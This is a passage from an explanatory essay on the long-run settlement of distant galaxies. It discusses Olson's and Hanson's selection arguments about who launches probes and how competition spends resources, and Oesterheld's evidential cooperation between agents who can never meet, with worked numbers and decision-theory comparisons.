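If no agreement holds, the outcome may depend on who is most willing to launch. Olson argues that people who oppose all settlement can't succeed by persuasion alone. If they prevented every launch for 1,000 years and then a single self-copying probe got away, the distant universe would end up much as if they had never tried, because so short a delay puts almost nothing out of reach.

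Restraint therefore has to be practically permanent. If the chance of a launch were 1 per cent each century, the chance of going 100,000 years without one would be about 1 in 23,000. Olson concludes that determined opponents would have to send out their own probes, which would occupy every world they could and do nothing except keep others away. Such opponents have a universe-wide goal, so a party with purely local goals would have no reason to join them.

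People who care only about home might still want to help settle a dispute over distant galaxies, because it could lead to violence on Earth. A probe travelling at 51 per cent of light speed would reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years before one travelling at 50 per cent, which might be enough time to take over the whole galaxy. The first group to launch could therefore lose to a faster probe launched later, so Olson fears that it would try to stop everyone else from launching, possibly by violence.

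The same kind of selection could happen between civilisations. Suppose many of them begin at the same time, so far apart that their settlements never meet, and all have probes that travel at nine-tenths of light speed. Some will settle places that can never report back. How much of the settled volume these willing civilisations end up with depends on where the others stop:

| Where the unwilling civilisations stop | Volume settled by a willing civilisation, compared with an unwilling one | Share of civilisations that must be willing to hold half the settled volume |
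|---|---|---|
| At the return-signal radius | 6.9 times as much | 13% |
| 210 million light years from home (Hooper's farthest stars) | about 360,000 times as much | 1 in 360,000 |
| In their own galaxy | about 15 billion times as much | 1 in 15 billion |

If most civilisations never leave their own galaxies, those willing to settle without return will occupy almost everywhere else, even if they are very rare. If the others instead expand to the return-signal radius, the farthest a purely local goal could justify, willing civilisations that made up 1 per cent of the total would hold only about 6.5 per cent of the settled volume. Their advantage over civilisations that stop at that radius can never be more than eight to one, because our universe has a horizon. Without one, they could keep expanding until they held nearly everything, however rare they were at the start. The advantage would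 be smaller if civilisations were close enough together for the unwilling to block their path.

Settlers who each care only about their own surroundings can willingly spread from galaxy to galaxy, as can settlers with aggregative goals, so finding a settlement in a remote place would be little evidence of why its founders went there.

### Does competition burn up what it wins?

The economist Hanson (1998) argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that selection could also determine how settlers behave. In his model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first can keep it. The model assumes that settlers' values differ or change, that each colony decides for itself, and that the process continues long enough for the fastest-spreading behaviour to take over at the frontier.

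The number of seeds that an oasis can expect to deliver to the next one is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources available for launching, C is what each seed uses, and A is the number that must set out for one to survive. Settlers at the front choose how long to wait, how far to send their seeds and how fast, so as to make the front advance as quickly as possible without dying out. This means that G can't stay above 1. If two seeds usually survived, some settlers could launch earlier with half the resources, still replace themselves, and get ahead of everyone else. So even if an oasis can build a million seeds, on average only one of them founds a new colony.

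Settlers who fall behind but keep the preferences of those at the front have little interest in building a lasting civilisation. They use whatever resources allow rapid growth and hurry after the front. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. If he is right, competition might fill the one-way region with settlers while preventing most of what an aggregative founder wanted to do there.

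But a founder could plan for this by having its probes spread almost as fast as any competitor's until no empty galaxies remained within reach, and only then begin to create happy lives. The instructions for doing so might take up very little of a probe's memory, which already has to hold star maps and designs for machinery. If carrying them made the probe slower by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years, and bad luck could easily delay it more than that.

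The plan works only if the speed disadvantage is very small. Over 10 billion light years, a probe slower by one part in a million would fall 10,000 light years behind, and its competitor could take a substantial part of a galaxy before it arrived. A probe slower by 1 per cent would fall 100 million light years behind and lose many galaxies.

Cosmic expansion helps patient settlers because it limits how far the race can go. Hanson left the evolution of the universe out of his model, so small differences in speed had unlimited time to add up. Expansion creates a horizon, so the number of galaxies left to win eventually falls to zero, and settlers have no reason to burn the last galaxies' resources to go faster. They could start saving resources well before then, once extra speed would win them very little.

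Settlers would still need to remember their original purpose after billions of years of racing, though machines that check their instructions against other copies might change far more slowly than living things. They would also need to defend any galaxy they reached. If attackers had the advantage, settlers might have to use all their resources for weapons and never create the happy lives they had intended.

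*Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, gives another reason for uncertainty. It points out that evolution has many generations to act on in Hanson's model, where journeys are short, but few in long-range settlement. Hops of 10 light years would require about 1.5 billion generations to reach the edge of the reachable region, while direct flights from home would require only one. Competition might lead to different strategies when settlement is long-range.

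According to Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. An agreement before the first launch could prevent much of the waste, but only if it could stop anyone from breaking away.

All this is a prediction about who will live in distant galaxies, and it gives nobody a reason to adopt those settlers' values. People who have more children leave more descendants, but somebody who doesn't want children isn't making a mistake. Hanson says his analysis could guide early settlers if they directly valued having descendants who win this competition. An agent that cares only about the Milky Way has no such aim, so by its own standards it loses nothing if others fill the one-way region.

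When agents compete, the value of a launch to an aggregative agent depends on what a rival would otherwise do with the galaxy. If G is now the value of the agent's own settlement and R is the value, to the agent, of the rival's, the agent gains G − R by getting there first. With G at 100 and R at 90, it gains 10. If the rival would fill the galaxy with suffering and R is −500, it gains 600. An agent may therefore have little reason to race against competitors with similar values but a very strong reason to race against cruel ones.

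### Can agents who never meet cooperate?

Some civilisations may lie beyond the event horizon, which makes ordinary trade with them impossible. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that an agent may still have reason to take their goals into account.

He begins with a thought experiment adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think in very similar ways each receive a letter and must reply without talking to the others. Anyone who replies "C" gives each of the other 19 people $2, while anyone who replies "D" gets $5. Each person cares only about their own money.

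A player gets $5 more by choosing D, whatever the others do. But each player gets $38 if everybody chooses C and only $5 if everybody chooses D. Hofstadter argued for choosing C, because people who reason alike will probably choose alike. He called this superrationality.

Suppose a player's choice of C is evidence of what the other 19 have chosen, though it doesn't cause their choices, and it raises the probability that each of them has also chosen C by d. The player can then expect an extra 19 × $2 × d, or $38d. This is more than $5 if the players are alike enough for d to be above about 13 percentage points.

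Oesterheld thinks that agents in a very large universe are in a similar position if they care about what happens in each other's regions. For example, an agent that wants only to reduce suffering may have already removed most of it nearby. It can either reduce suffering a little more, which is worth 1 to it, or create a happy society that makes art and studies science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other goals. One of those agents may live among many suffering creatures that it could help while giving up little of what it wants. If the two agents reason alike, each one's decision to help the other is evidence that the other will do the same.

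In general, cooperation is worthwhile on this view if

N × d × b > c,

where N is the number of similar reasoners elsewhere, b is how much each could do for the agent's goal by cooperating, and c is what the agent gives up. With one such reasoner, b at 100 and c at 1, the agent should cooperate if d is more than 1 percentage point.

Cooperation with distant agents could change an aggregative agent's decision about settlement. A founder that sees no value in creating happy lives might still settle a galaxy with happy people because distant agents would value them. It might also avoid a kind of settlement that many others would hate. Oesterheld suggests that all cooperators should aim to maximise the same weighted sum of their goals. They can't ask each other what those goals are, but he thinks the study of biological and cultural evolution offers at least weak evidence about them.

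*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the situation as a collective prisoner's dilemma, because the agents can't communicate or enforce an agreement. It also discusses how campaigning for your own values may cancel out, because your decision to campaign is evidence that people elsewhere are campaigning for different ones.

A fixed local goal rules out this kind of cooperation. If an agent cares only about the Milky Way, agents beyond the event horizon can't affect anything it values, so b is zero. Then N × d × b is also zero, even if there are infinitely many similar reasoners and they always make the same choice. Similarly, Oesterheld notes that we can't benefit agents who don't care about our part of the universe.

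### Two possible exceptions

One suggested exception involves choosing a policy before knowing which agent one will be. Suppose you have an equal chance of turning out to be a local agent or an aggregative agent in another part of the universe. If the local agent founds a settlement, it loses 0.001 of its utility and the aggregative agent gains 0.5. Before you know which you are, the policy of founding the settlement has an expected value of

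½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.001 ≈ 0.25.

You would therefore want the local agent to found it. But once you learn that you are the local agent, founding it loses you 0.001 and gains you nothing. You would have reason to found it only if you thought a rational agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before knowing its goals. Oesterheld favours building this "updatelessness" into how one makes decisions. The calculation also assumes that, before knowing your goals, you would count the two agents' utilities equally. An agent that has only ever cared about the Milky Way could reject that assumption.

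Not knowing where it is doesn't by itself give a local agent a reason to settle distant space. Suppose two local agents live in identical regions, neither can affect the other's region, and neither knows which region it is in. Each can still benefit its home by acting where it is, and would gain nothing from a settlement far away.

The second exception is that the agent might be living in a simulation. A civilisation it takes to be unreachable could be running the computer that contains its whole world, and could reward it for launching a probe. Suppose there is a chance s of such a reward, worth r to the agent, and a chance t that the simulators would instead impose a penalty h. The agent should launch if

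s × r − t × h > c.

Simulators could reward an agent that cares about its own surroundings, wherever they are, because they can change those surroundings. They could reward an agent that cares about the Milky Way only if "the Milky Way" means the galaxy it sees around it, simulated or not. If its goal concerns a real galaxy outside the simulation that the simulators can't reach, they have nothing to offer it. Simulators who can reward an agent are in causal contact with it, so this is closer to ordinary trade than to cooperation without contact. The agent also has no obvious way to tell whether simulators would be more likely to reward a launch or to punish one.

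### A disputed theory of choice

The argument for cooperation without contact depends on a disputed view of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. The theory recommends D in the letter game, since nobody's reply affects anyone else's. Evidential decision theory recommends C if the players are similar enough.

The case for C is strongest when the other players are exact copies in the same situation, because it is hard to believe that one would choose C while the rest chose D. Civilisations in distant galaxies would be much less alike, and nobody knows how closely their choices would match. Oesterheld accepts that an agent usually learns little about people on Earth from its own choice, because it has other evidence about them. For agents it can never observe, its own choice may be some of the best evidence available. The proposal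 also requires a universe large enough to contain many similar reasoners, though an infinite one brings back the problem of comparing infinite totals.

Research on the idea has continued since 2017. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work as recent as 2025, though the organisation says the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

An aggregative agent that is unsure which theory is right might give some weight to cooperation, since a large N could make even a small d important. An agent with a fixed local goal doesn't need to decide which theory is right, because under either one it has no reason to cooperate with agents it can never meet.
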